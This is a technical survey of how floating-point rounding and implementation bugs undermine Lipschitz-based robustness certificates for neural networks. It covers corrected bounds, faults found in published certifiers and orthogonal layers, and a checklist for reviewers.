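Rounding can also cause errors in the certifier's own calculations. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) attacked linear classifiers and, for about half of the random ones in 100 dimensions, found a misclassified input whose computed distance was within the computed radius. The share fell to about 5% when they required the true distance to be within the radius. A solver-based verifier also wrongly certified 15.8% of the images they attacked on an ordinarily trained digit network.

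Subtracting a small constant from every radius does not solve this, because the error depends on the number and size of the values. Jin and colleagues constructed a classifier whose radius was still too large after they subtracted 0.1. Interval arithmetic, which rounds the radius down, reduced the attack's success rate on random linear classifiers to zero. The same precaution applies to margin/(√2·L), but it does not cover rounding inside the network.

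The size and sign of that rounding depend on the machine. Evaluated from left to right in float32, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, but 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. In float64, both give 1. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks with hidden behaviour that depends on such differences. With the same weights, one network classified 98.11% of digit images correctly in some environments and 0.11% in others. All ten verifier configurations they tested missed the behaviour that depended on precision and the hardest case that depended on the order of addition.

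Szász and colleagues also proved that interval arithmetic that adds the terms in one order encloses the exact sum, but may not enclose the sum that a machine computes in another order. They conclude that a practical verifier has to make strong assumptions about the deployment environment. However, the verifier need not assume a particular order of addition, because the classical error bound, about n·u times the sum of the absolute values of the products, holds for every order.

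### Counterexamples to a formally verified certifier

A Lipschitz-based certifier is incomplete too, and its product bound is usually loose. Murray tested whether this looseness is large enough to cover the rounding error, using the verified certifier of Tobler and colleagues. That certifier computes in exact fractions, so rounding errors could arise only when the network itself ran.

In the first search, Murray looked for a certified point and a second point within its certified radius that the rounded network classifies differently. The search started from a test image, crossed the decision boundary and narrowed down the crossing point by repeated halving. Murray collected 30 such pairs for each of three networks in each format and checked every pair in exact arithmetic.

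| Format in which the network runs | Radii of the refuted certificates |
|---|---|
| float16 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ |
| float32 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| float64 | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The float32 radii are far too small to matter in practice, but they show that the certifier is unsound for the network as executed.

The second search was closer to how people use certificates. For each test image certified at the standard radius (0.3 for MNIST, 0.25 for Fashion MNIST and 0.141 for CIFAR-10), it looked within that radius for another valid 8-bit image that the float32 network classifies differently. It found none on the three ordinarily trained networks. Such an image can exist only if the combined rounding errors at the two images exceed the surplus margin plus the overestimate in the Lipschitz bound. In float32 these errors are tiny, and most images have surplus margin.

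For the third test, Murray assumed an adversary who chooses the network's parameters. He altered the three networks so that large quantities cancel in exact arithmetic but leave magnified rounding errors in float32. The Lipschitz constants stayed the same, and the digit network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The same search now refuted certificates for ordinary test images at the standard radii.

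| Altered network | Refuted certificates | Share of all certificates |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 370 | 7.9% |

The search can miss counterexamples, so these counts are lower bounds. Requiring orthogonal weights would not rule out such a network, because a norm check measures only the Lipschitz constants. Anyone who certifies a network from an untrusted source therefore needs a bound on the rounding error.

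### How far rounding can move a layer's output

Murray computes two numbers for each layer. The first, r, is an upper bound on the length of the layer's exact output for every input within ε of x. The second, d, is an upper bound on the distance between the exact output and the rounded one. They start at r₀ = ‖x‖ + ε and d₀ = 0, because the network receives the input exactly as stored. For a layer with weight matrix W, bias b and n inputs, and an activation with Lipschitz constant 1,

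r_new = ‖W‖ · r + ‖b‖,

d_new = (‖W‖ + c·‖|W|‖) · d + c·‖|W|‖ · r + u·‖b‖.

Here |W| is the matrix of absolute values of the entries of W, and c = (1 + u)^(n+1) − 1, which is about (n + 1)u when (n + 1)u is small. The formula for d also has a term for results too close to zero for the format. This term is around 10⁻⁴¹ for a float32 layer of width 1,024.

The first part of the formula for d is the deviation already in the layer's input, which the layer stretches by at most ‖W‖, and the rest is rounding error that the layer adds. Positive and negative products may cancel in a sum, but their rounding errors may not, so the bound depends on the norm of |W|, which can be much larger than the norm of W.

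These error formulas hold only if no result overflows (exceeds the largest number in the format). For every row of W, the sum of the absolute products is at most the row's norm times r + d, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Murray checks that the largest of these bounds, increased by the rounding allowance and the largest bias, fits in the format. No single product may overflow either. The program checks each layer for overflow using the previous layer's d before it computes the new d.

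Overflow is rarely a concern in an orthogonal network, because no row has norm above 1. With an input of norm 29 and no biases, no exact value in the network can exceed about 29, and float16 can represent values up to 65,504.

### The corrected check

The certifier measures the rounded margin only at x, but it must guarantee that the rounded margin is positive at every x′ within ε of x. The argument has three steps.

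1. The rounded margin at x′ is at least the exact margin at x′ minus e(ε), a bound on the rounding error in the margin anywhere in the ball of radius ε.
2. The exact margin at x′ is at least the exact margin at x minus √2·L·ε.
3. The exact margin at x is at least the observed margin minus e(0), the same error bound for x alone.

The certificate is therefore valid for the rounded network if

margin − √2·L·ε − e(0) − e(ε) > 0.

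Murray uses the finer form of the constant, with the distance between the last layer's two rows in place of √2. If those rows are w and v, with biases b and b′, and d and r come from the layer before, the error bound is

e = (‖w − v‖ + c·‖|w| + |v|‖) · d + c·‖|w| + |v|‖ · r + u(|b| + |b′|),

again apart from a tiny term for results near zero. The absolute values of the two rows add up because the program rounds the two scores separately. For e(0) the recurrence starts from ‖x‖, and for e(ε) it starts from ‖x‖ + ε.

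The guarantee covers every x′ in the ball that is representable in the format, which includes every input from the ball that the deployed network could receive. Any input that passes the corrected check also passes the old one, so the correction can only remove certificates.

The bound assumes that tiny results round to the nearest representable number, whereas TensorFlow replaces them with zero in float32. Murray gives larger constants for that case, but the change is on the order of 10⁻³⁸ per operation, too small to affect float32 certificates in practice.

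### Measuring the error with a float64 run

The recurrence uses worst-case assumptions about rounding at every layer. Before deployment, a designer can replace some of them with measurements by also running the network in float64.

For e(0), the program measures the distance between the float32 and float64 outputs of the next-to-last layer. It adds the recurrence's bound for the float64 run, which is negligible, and uses the total in place of d.

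A single run cannot measure e(ε), because e(ε) covers a whole ball of inputs, but the float64 run can still tighten the lengths r. At each layer, the program sums the measured length at x, ε times the product of the norms up to that layer, and the float64 error bound. In many networks this total is much smaller than the worst-case r, because real images do not line up with the direction that each layer stretches most.

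### Certified rates

Murray tested six dense ReLU networks in float32. HIGGS is a particle-physics dataset with two classes, and the two EMNIST datasets contain handwritten characters in 62 and 47 classes. The table gives the percentage of test inputs that were certified, including misclassified ones.

| Network | Exact arithmetic assumed | Corrected check | Corrected check with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
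| MNIST | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS, width 1,024 | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

The corrected check rejected every certificate that the searches had refuted and certified nothing on the three altered networks at the standard radii. It takes a few milliseconds per input on a laptop.

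The loss on CIFAR-10 is large because the inputs are long relative to the radius ε. Rounding error grows with the length of the input, while the margin that the exact certificate requires grows with ε. CIFAR-10 images have an average norm of 29.2, which is 207 times ε. For the 62-class EMNIST network, the ratio is 35. That network has the same hidden layers and loses only 1.16 points, so network size does not explain the large loss on CIFAR-10. On average, the two error terms together were 1.09 times the required margin for CIFAR-10 and 0.08 times for EMNIST.

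As the width of HIGGS networks increased from 128 to 1,024, the share of certificates lost to the correction rose from 0.42 to 5.93 percentage points. The measurements recovered about four fifths of this loss.

In float64, the corrected check certified the same inputs as the check that assumes exact arithmetic. In float16, it certified nothing, with or without measurements. The program rejects any network with n·u ≥ 1, including the CIFAR-10 network, whose first layer has 3,072 inputs and therefore n·u = 1.5 in float16.

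### Comparison with ERAN

ERAN, from ETH Zürich, is the only other public verifier Murray knows of that accounts for the network's rounding and can handle networks of this size. Its GPUPoly component bounds each neuron by linear expressions in the previous layer's neurons and allows for rounding in every product in that analysis.

GPUPoly's unmodified float32 mode also does its own analysis in float32, and it verified almost nothing on four of five networks. Murray therefore modified it to do the analysis in float64 while allowing for float32 rounding in the products. The table gives certified accuracy as a percentage.

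| Network | Murray, exact | Murray, float32 with measurements | GPUPoly, exact | GPUPoly, float32, modified | GPUPoly, float32, as shipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 | 90.46 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 | 0.02 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 | 0.00 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 | 0.00 |

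On CIFAR-10, GPUPoly's more precise analysis outperforms the Lipschitz method in exact arithmetic but does worse once both tools allow for rounding. GPUPoly's rounding allowances compound through the width and depth of its analysis, whereas the Lipschitz method adds one error term to the margin.

The comparison favours GPUPoly in two ways. GPUPoly certifies a smaller region, a box that fits inside the Euclidean ball. The modified version also leaves out part of the float32 rounding in the additions, so it isn't a sound float32 verifier, and a sound version would do no better. But all the networks were trained for Lipschitz certification, which favours Murray's method. Murray's method reportedly took 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop processor, against 92 to 547 for GPUPoly on a graphics card, but its times leave out the one-off norm computation.

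Murray accepts the GPUPoly developers' claim that its certificates hold for any order of addition. The results of Szász and colleagues give reason for caution, because DeepPoly, the CPU version of the same analysis, missed their hardest order-dependent network.

### A calculation for an orthogonal network of width 1,024

None of these six networks has orthogonal layers. The following calculation applies Murray's recurrence to an orthogonal network and is not a published result. It assumes square layers of width 1,024, no biases, an activation that meets the theorem's conditions, and an input of norm 29, which is about the norm of a CIFAR-10 image.

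The entries of a typical orthogonal matrix of this width behave like independent random numbers with standard deviation 1/32. Their average absolute value is about 0.0249, so |W| has a norm of about 0.0249 × 1,024, or 25.5, although W has norm 1. The norm of |W| ranges from 1, for a matrix that only reorders its inputs, to 32, for a matrix whose entries all have the same absolute value.

In float32, c is 1,025 × 2⁻²⁴, or 0.000061. Each layer therefore adds about 0.000061 × 25.5 × 29 = 0.045 to the worst-case deviation. The exact output never gets shorter, so the last layer adds as much as the first. The next table assumes that the last layer has orthonormal rows and that L = 1. The certificate for radius 36/255 then needs a margin of 0.20 before any allowance for rounding.

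| Hidden layers | Worst-case deviation d | Extra margin for rounding | Total margin needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.045 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.091 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 1.29 | 1.49 |
| 19 | 0.87 | 2.47 | 2.67 |

With two hidden layers, the allowance for rounding exceeds the margin of 0.20 that the radius itself requires. A network with five hidden layers would need a margin of 0.85 to certify the same radius. In the 256-million-parameter network of Hu and colleagues, only 43.3% of the test images were certified at a radius of 108/255, which corresponds to a margin of about 0.6. If the first layer takes all 3,072 pixel values as input, it adds 0.14 to the deviation, because its sums are three times as long.

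The 20-layer example in the previous section needed only 0.014 of extra margin to cover its imperfect orthogonality. The proven allowance for rounding while the network runs is more than a hundred times larger.

The actual errors are almost certainly far smaller. *Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic* (Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues, 2025) analyses both worst-case and random errors. According to slides by PEQUAN (2025), a French research group, the factor n in the paper's bound falls to about √n if the rounding errors average to zero, and to a constant if the weights do too. Replacing n with √n would reduce the bound from 0.045 per layer to about 0.0015. If the products also have random signs, a rough estimate of the typical deviation is 0.00002 per layer. But these figures describe probable errors, and Murray's altered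 networks show that an adversary can cause improbable ones.

Measurements help less here than in the ReLU networks. A float64 run would remove nearly all of e(0), which is half of the extra margin, but it would hardly reduce e(ε), because an orthogonal network preserves lengths and its actual outputs are already as long as the worst-case r. With 19 hidden layers, the extra margin would still be about 1.24.

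Either of two changes gives a small proven allowance. The first is to run the network in float64, which divides the extra margin by 2²⁹ and leaves about 5 × 10⁻⁹ for 19 hidden layers. The second is to add the products in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on, so that each product passes through ten additions instead of up to 1,023. By a standard result in numerical analysis, c then falls to about 12u, and the extra margin for 19 hidden layers falls from 2.47 to about 0.03. This second bound is valid only if the deployed program adds in that order, so a certificate that uses it depends on the multiplication routine as well as the weights.

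### Parts of 1-Lipschitz networks that the theorem leaves out

Murray's theorem requires an activation that acts on each value separately, maps zero to zero, has a known Lipschitz constant and causes no rounding. ReLU and absolute value meet all four conditions.

- **Sorting activations.** MaxMin and GroupSort only compare and move values, so they are exact, but they act on groups of values. The recurrence itself uses only the facts that the activation is exact, maps zero to zero and never increases a distance. Its derivation therefore also works for sorting, although the machine-checked theorem does not cover that case.
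- **ℓ2 pooling.** Hu and colleagues combine the values at different positions by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, and each of these operations rounds. The error is easy to bound because squares cannot cancel. For 64 positions and a vector of norm 29, it is at most about 0.00006, much less than the allowance for one matrix product.
- **Residual connections and separate batch normalization.** Both add rounding steps that the recurrence omits. Murray expects each to need one more term, and the same goes for smooth activations such as tanh.
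- **Convolutions.** A convolution that computes each output as an ordinary sum of products probably fits the theorem already, given a bound on its norm and on the norm of its absolute values. Winograd and Fourier methods compute the same output by other operations, so they need a different error bound.

Shifting values between positions, which Hu and colleagues use instead of convolutions, adds no rounding at all.

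Low-precision formats are harder to handle. Murray's program rejects a network of width 1,024 that runs entirely in bfloat16, because n·u is 4. Adding 16-bit products in float32 reduces the error considerably, but the theorem doesn't yet model this, so it gives no usable certificate for such a network.

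## Faults found in published certifiers and layers

Truncation and rounding errors remain even when a program works as intended. Several groups have tested published certifiers and 1-Lipschitz layers and found mistakes with much larger effects.

### Three faults in the code for globally robust networks

In 2021 Klas Leino, Zifan Wang and Matt Fredrikson introduced globally robust networks, which use Lipschitz bounds to train a classifier and to certify its predictions. Their program adds an extra output, ⊥, to the class scores. To compute ⊥, it increases each other class's score by the most that an input change of size ε could raise it relative to the top score, then takes the largest result. If ⊥ exceeds the top score, the program does not certify the prediction. The layers need not be orthogonal, and the program estimates their norms by power iteration. Tobler and colleagues found three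 faults in the program, each of which makes it certify inputs that are not robust.

Power iteration divides a vector by its length in every round. To prevent division by zero, the program first adds 10⁻⁹ to the length. The vector's length is about the square of the layer's norm, so for a layer of norm 10⁻⁵ it is about 10⁻¹⁰, a tenth of the added constant.

Tobler and colleagues show the effect on a network with one input, one hidden neuron of weight 10⁻⁵ and two outputs with weights 1 and −1. The iteration's vector v should keep length 1, but its length falls to 0.091, 0.0090, 0.00090 and 0.00009 in four rounds. The program computed the hidden layer's norm as 9.43 × 10⁻⁶, which is 6% too low. A short v does not cause this error by itself, because its length cancels in the ratio ‖Wv‖/‖v‖. However, the reported figure matches a program that runs four rounds and also adds 10⁻⁹ to ‖v‖² in this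 ratio. A fifth round would then return only 27% of the true norm, so more rounds would make the estimate worse.

To exploit the fault, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST classifier with 98.45% accuracy and no special robustness. They then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. The two changes cancel, so the scores and the true Lipschitz bound stay essentially the same. If the halved layer starts with norm 1, its squared norm drops below 10⁻⁹ after about 15 halvings, and the estimate collapses.

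The certifier then reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were both correctly classified and robust at radius 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images. For comparison, the best network that Li and colleagues trained for robustness reached 56.4% at the same radius.

**Underflow.** The Lipschitz constant of 0 comes from a separate fault. The toy network has one input and two outputs, with weights t and −t, where t is 1.18 × 10⁻³⁸, the smallest positive float32 number with full precision. The difference between its scores has Lipschitz constant 2t, but the program returned 0 and certified every output at every radius, even though the network predicts one class for positive inputs and the other for negative ones. The likely cause is squaring, because (2t)² is about 5.5 × 10⁻⁷⁶, far below the smallest positive float32 number.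 Tobler and colleagues trained the network for 100 epochs on the inputs t and −t, but the gradients also came out as 0, so the weights never changed.

Their own certifier returned 7.3 × 10⁻¹² for this network, which is a valid upper bound but 3 × 10²⁶ times too large. The excess comes from the square-root routine, which starts at 1, approaches the root from above and stops once a step changes the value by no more than 10⁻¹¹.

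**Tied scores.** The program should have left out only the winning class when it computed ⊥, but it left out every class whose score equalled the winning score. If all scores were equal, no other class remained, ⊥ became minus infinity, and the program certified the input at any radius, although the input lay exactly on a decision boundary. An attacker who knows the weights can find such an input by gradient descent, as Tobler and colleagues did for networks trained on MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10.

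Tobler and colleagues told the developers that the added constant and the treatment of ties were bugs. They attribute the underflow to floating-point arithmetic itself.

Adding 10⁻⁹ changes almost nothing in a layer whose singular values are all near 1. But such constants are common, and their effect depends on where in the computation they are added. The Cholesky method in the library of Boissin and colleagues adds a small ε to the diagonal of WWᵀ before factoring it. In exact arithmetic, this turns each singular value s into s/√(s² + ε), which is always below 1, so the layer remains 1-Lipschitz.

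### What the formal proof covers

The certifier of Tobler and colleagues takes a vector of scores, a radius and a table of Lipschitz bounds. Their theorem states that if the certifier returns "certified", every input that produces those scores is robust at that radius, for every network that satisfies the bounds. The Dafny verifier checked this theorem for the code itself, including the norm bounds, square roots, product over the layers and final comparison, which rules out all three faults.

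The user still has to trust several things:

- **The definitions.** A person has to read the Dafny definitions of a network and of robustness and agree that they are the right ones.
- **The axioms.** Besides the two facts about norms behind Gram iteration, the proof assumes the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. All of these are standard mathematics.
- **The tools.** These are the Dafny verifier, its compiler and the library for exact fractions.
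- **The data.** The certifier cannot tell whether the deployed network has the weights in the file, or whether it produced the scores.
- **The arithmetic of the network.** The theorem describes a network that computes with real numbers, which is the gap that Murray later closed for dense networks.

The proof also covers only dense ReLU networks without biases. Tobler and colleagues expect that adding biases would be straightforward and that extending the proof to convolutions is possible. Most published orthogonal networks use convolutions and MaxMin, so the theorem does not yet cover them.

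### How Orthogonium tests its layers

Boissin and colleagues test their layers numerically instead. A convolution is a linear map, so feeding it an image that is 1 at one position and 0 elsewhere gives one column of its matrix. The test program repeats this for every position and channel, then computes all the singular values of the full matrix. The method works for any padding and stride but is practical only for small inputs, so the tests use 8 × 8 images. Small images also help reveal padding errors, because the border is a large part of the image.

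For larger inputs, the tests use faster methods that exploit the structure of a convolution, such as the bounds of Delattre and colleagues. Running both the fast methods and the exact decomposition on the small images checks one against the other. The tests vary the kernel size, stride, dilation, grouping and number of channels, and confirm that the library rejects combinations for which no orthogonal convolution exists.

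Boissin and colleagues give the tolerance on the singular values as 10⁻⁴, rising to 5 × 10⁻³ for some methods. But one passage in their appendix gives 10⁻⁴ for all the checks, so a user who relies on the tolerance should look it up in the test code.

For activations, the program draws small random inputs, computes the Jacobian (the matrix of partial derivatives) at each, and checks that its largest singular value is at most 1.0001. It runs the same check on layers with trainable weights before and after ten training steps. Boissin and colleagues report that these tests trigger failures in under three seconds on a laptop.

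### A √2-Lipschitz activation and other mistakes in layers

The activation tests exposed a fault in the Householder activation that Singla and Feizi published in 2022. This activation divides the channels into pairs and treats each pair as a point in the plane. It reflects points on one side of a line through the origin across that line and leaves the others unchanged. A reflection preserves length, so the activation should be 1-Lipschitz. Boissin and colleagues report that the original version lacked a factor of 1/√2 and was therefore √2-Lipschitz. After they added the factor, all singular values were within 10⁻⁵ of 1.

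Twenty such activations in sequence could multiply distances by (√2)²⁰, or 1,024, far more than any orthogonalization error discussed so far. Boissin and colleagues do not say which published certificates, if any, used the faulty version. A reflection defined by a unit vector needs no extra factor, so the fault was probably in a particular implementation. Other groups have adopted the activation, including Xu, Li and Li in *LOT*, so a mistake in shared code could affect the certificates of several papers.

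The technical appendix of *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* reports another fault, in explicitly constructed orthogonal (ECO) convolutions. Two checks on the trained network showed that the original ECO code did not produce 1-Lipschitz layers, at least in that benchmark's architecture.

One check used power iteration on every linear layer and found norms other than 1. The other measured the spread of a batch of images at each layer, meaning the average squared distance of the layer's outputs from their mean. A 1-Lipschitz layer f cannot increase the spread, because each output is at least as close to f(μ) as its input was to the batch mean μ, and the outputs' average squared distance from their own mean is no larger than from f(μ). In the ECO network, the spread grew between some consecutive layers. This check takes almost no extra work, but it can miss a layer that stretches only a few directions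 and shrinks the rest.

Boissin and colleagues also point out that the proof for skew orthogonal convolutions (SOC) assumes circular padding, while the code pads with zeros. They consider the effect on the Lipschitz constant hard to determine, but the bound of 1 still holds, apart from truncation and rounding errors. In the zero-padded matrix, the block that links positions i and j is still the kernel entry K(i − j), and the kernel satisfies K(−a) = −K(a)ᵀ. The matrix is therefore still skew-symmetric, and its exponential is orthogonal. If a program first multiplies the series out into one large kernel, as Orthogonium does, the norm is still at most 1, because zero padding cannot raise the norm of a convolution that is orthogonal on an infinite plane.

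### Passing a test is weaker than proving a bound

If each of 20 layers passes at the loosest tolerance, 0.005, the product of their norms can reach 1.005²⁰, or about 1.105. A certified radius of 36/255 that assumes L = 1 would then be proved only up to 32.6/255. At the strictest tolerance, 0.0001, the product can reach 1.002, and the proved radius is 35.9/255.

Even these figures hold only for the tested layers. A unit test usually runs on freshly initialized weights or after a few training steps, whereas a certificate concerns the weights at the end of training. Boissin and colleagues warn that the learning rate, weight decay and number of iterations can affect orthogonality, and recommend a check that users can perform after each training run.

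A layer's norm also depends on the size of the test image. With zero padding, a layer that takes each value in a sequence and subtracts the next one has norm 1.966 on 8 values and 1.998 on 32. A layer can therefore meet a tolerance on a small input but not on a larger one, unless its kernel is orthogonal on the infinite plane.

The largest Jacobian norm found by sampling random inputs is only a lower bound on the activation's Lipschitz constant, because the samples may miss the worst input. This hardly matters for MaxMin, since every piece of the function only reorders values and so has the same norm. It matters more for a residual block with many neurons, where random samples cover very few of the pieces.

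A failed test can prove that a layer is not 1-Lipschitz, but a pass is much weaker evidence that it is. The exact decomposition of a finished layer comes closest to a proof, and would be one if it allowed for its own rounding error and were done at the image size in use. Tests are still indispensable because they catch coding errors, such as the missing factor of √2, that a proof about the formula would not have found.

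### What papers report about their own layers

Papers on orthogonal layers differ in what they report about how close their layers come to orthogonality. The table lists three that report both a setting and a measurement.

| Layer | Training | Evaluation | Published measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block convolutions (BCOP), Li and colleagues | 20 Björck rounds | 20 Björck rounds | singular values of one layer, before and after training |
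| SOC, Singla and Feizi | 6 terms of the series | 12 terms | largest norm of the skew-symmetric matrix, just below 1.8 |
| LOT, Xu and colleagues | 10 Newton rounds | 10 Newton rounds, in float64 | largest singular value of every layer in a 20-layer network, round by round |

Li and colleagues compared methods by plotting their singular values. BCOP's stay at 1 in the plot, while other methods push many towards 0, but the scale is too coarse to distinguish 1.000 from 1.001. Li and colleagues also aimed to hold every competing method to a Lipschitz constant of 1. One competitor divides by a norm estimated with ten rounds of power iteration, so its certificates are less well supported than BCOP's.

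Xu and colleagues sometimes saw their iteration become unstable after many rounds in 32-bit arithmetic, which is consistent with the weakness of methods that form the product VVᵀ (or VᵀV) only once. For evaluation, they therefore run the iteration once in float64 and convert the result to float32. In an appendix to *LOT* (2022), they report that every layer's largest singular value approached 1 from below and exceeded 0.9999 after eight rounds. From this they "safely assume" a Lipschitz bound of at most 1. They could have proved this bound for exact arithmetic, because LOT applies the same cubic to the singular values as Björck's first-order iteration. However, the final conversion to float32 can push some singular values slightly above 1.

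Xu and colleagues also handle zero padding soundly, by padding the image with zeros, applying the circular convolution and cropping the result.

*1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, by Prach, Brau and colleagues, covers seven kinds of layer and certifies all of them with L = 1. It checks the trained networks with power iteration and the batch spread. Where a layer's paper and code describe different algorithms, it bases its analysis of running time and memory on the code. A reader who knows only a paper's formulas may therefore not know which layer produced its results.

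The number of terms can be ambiguous. For SOC, Prach and colleagues give five terms in training and twelve in evaluation, while Singla and Feizi give six and twelve. The training figures would agree if Prach and colleagues were counting convolutions, since five convolutions plus the unchanged input make six terms. But twelve convolutions in evaluation would then make thirteen terms, enough to remove the tiny excess over 1 that twelve terms allow.

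The ambiguity has larger effects when the series has fewer terms. Boissin and colleagues normalize SOC differently and report that three or four iterations are then enough. Suppose the skew-symmetric matrix has norm at most 1. If three iterations means that the series ends at the third power, the singular values of the result lie between 0.972 and 1. If it means three terms in total, the series ends at the second power and the norm of the result can reach 1.118.

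The paper on adaptive orthogonal convolutions describes tests on singular values that allow a much looser tolerance for the Cholesky method than for Björck's iteration. Brau and colleagues give the formula for a block reflector layer as I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, which is exactly orthogonal if the inverse is exact. An error in the inverse that raises an eigenvalue of V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ from 1 to 1 + d raises the layer's norm to 1 + 2d. As with the Cholesky method, d can be about κ²u, where κ is the condition number of V and u is the unit roundoff. In float32 with κ = 100, the norm could then reach about 1.001. A paper on such layers should therefore report κ or the residual of the finished matrix rather than the number of rounds.

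### How much the deviations matter

Small deviations from orthogonality have little effect on comparisons between research methods. On CIFAR-10 at 36/255, certified accuracy in the comparison by Prach and colleagues ranged from 58.5% to 66.3% across layer types and model sizes. By the same interpolation as in the 20-layer example, a Lipschitz constant of 1.002 instead of 1 would remove one or two certificates in 10,000, and a constant of 1.105 would lower certified accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points. The Lipschitz constant of a converged float32 layer exceeds 1 by far less than either of these.

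The faulty certifier also did well in ordinary use. On three networks trained for global robustness, its certified share was only 0.02, 0.05 and 0.30 percentage points higher than that of Tobler and colleagues' verified certifier. Murray's search found no false certificates for test images on these networks at the standard radii.

But people rely on a guarantee when they cannot assume that a network is ordinary. The MNIST classifier with the rescaled layers had normal accuracy, and anyone could have posted it online with an apparently excellent robustness score. Tobler and colleagues note that a supplier who chooses only the initial weights can also exploit the fault, even if the user then trains the network for robustness. A residual check would reject a rescaled network that is supposed to be orthogonal, because a layer with norm 2⁻¹⁵ is far from orthogonal, but it would miss Murray's altered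 networks, where the rounding errors are hidden behind biases of a million or more.

The reassuring figures also depend on the code being correct. The errors from the missing √2, the wrong treatment of ties and the ECO layers were not small, and higher numerical precision would not have fixed them.

A paper that compares training methods can reasonably use L = 1 if it also reports the largest residual of its finished layers, but a certificate that someone will rely on needs a proved bound. Proving this bound for a dense orthogonal layer takes one matrix product in float64, so there is little reason to omit it from either the paper or the certificate.

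### Questions for a reviewer

1. **Which weights does the certificate cover?** The answer should be a stored file in a stated number format. If the program orthogonalizes the weights again whenever it loads the network, the certificate may describe different numbers.
2. **Is each layer's norm bounded or estimated?** Power iteration, a sampled Jacobian and an attack can all show that a bound is wrong, but none of them can establish one.
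3. **How does the bound allow for its own rounding?** Ask for the format of the calculation and the size of the allowance.
4. **Does the bound describe the layer that runs?** The padding, stride and image size should match those in use.
5. **How many rounds or terms did the evaluation use?** The authors should name the highest power in a series and say whether the published accuracies come from the same setting.
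6. **What lies between the weight matrices?** Activations, pooling, residual connections and input scaling all need a proved constant, and the radius should be in pixel values.
7. **Does the certifier pass tests with known answers?** It should refuse an input with tied scores. Halving one layer of a ReLU network without biases and doubling the next should leave every certified radius almost unchanged, however often the reviewer repeats it.
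8. **Is the result plausible?** A network with no robustness training that certifies nearly all its test images at a large radius more likely indicates a fault than a breakthrough.
9. **What covers rounding while the network runs?** If nothing does, the certificate holds only for exact arithmetic, and the authors should say so.
10. **Who supplied the weights?** If the supplier is not trusted, the reviewer should insist on a proved rounding allowance and look for very large biases and very small weights.
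11. **Which steps rest on a machine-checked proof, which on a proof by hand, and which only on tests?** The authors should also list the axioms and any unverified code between the theorem and the reported number.
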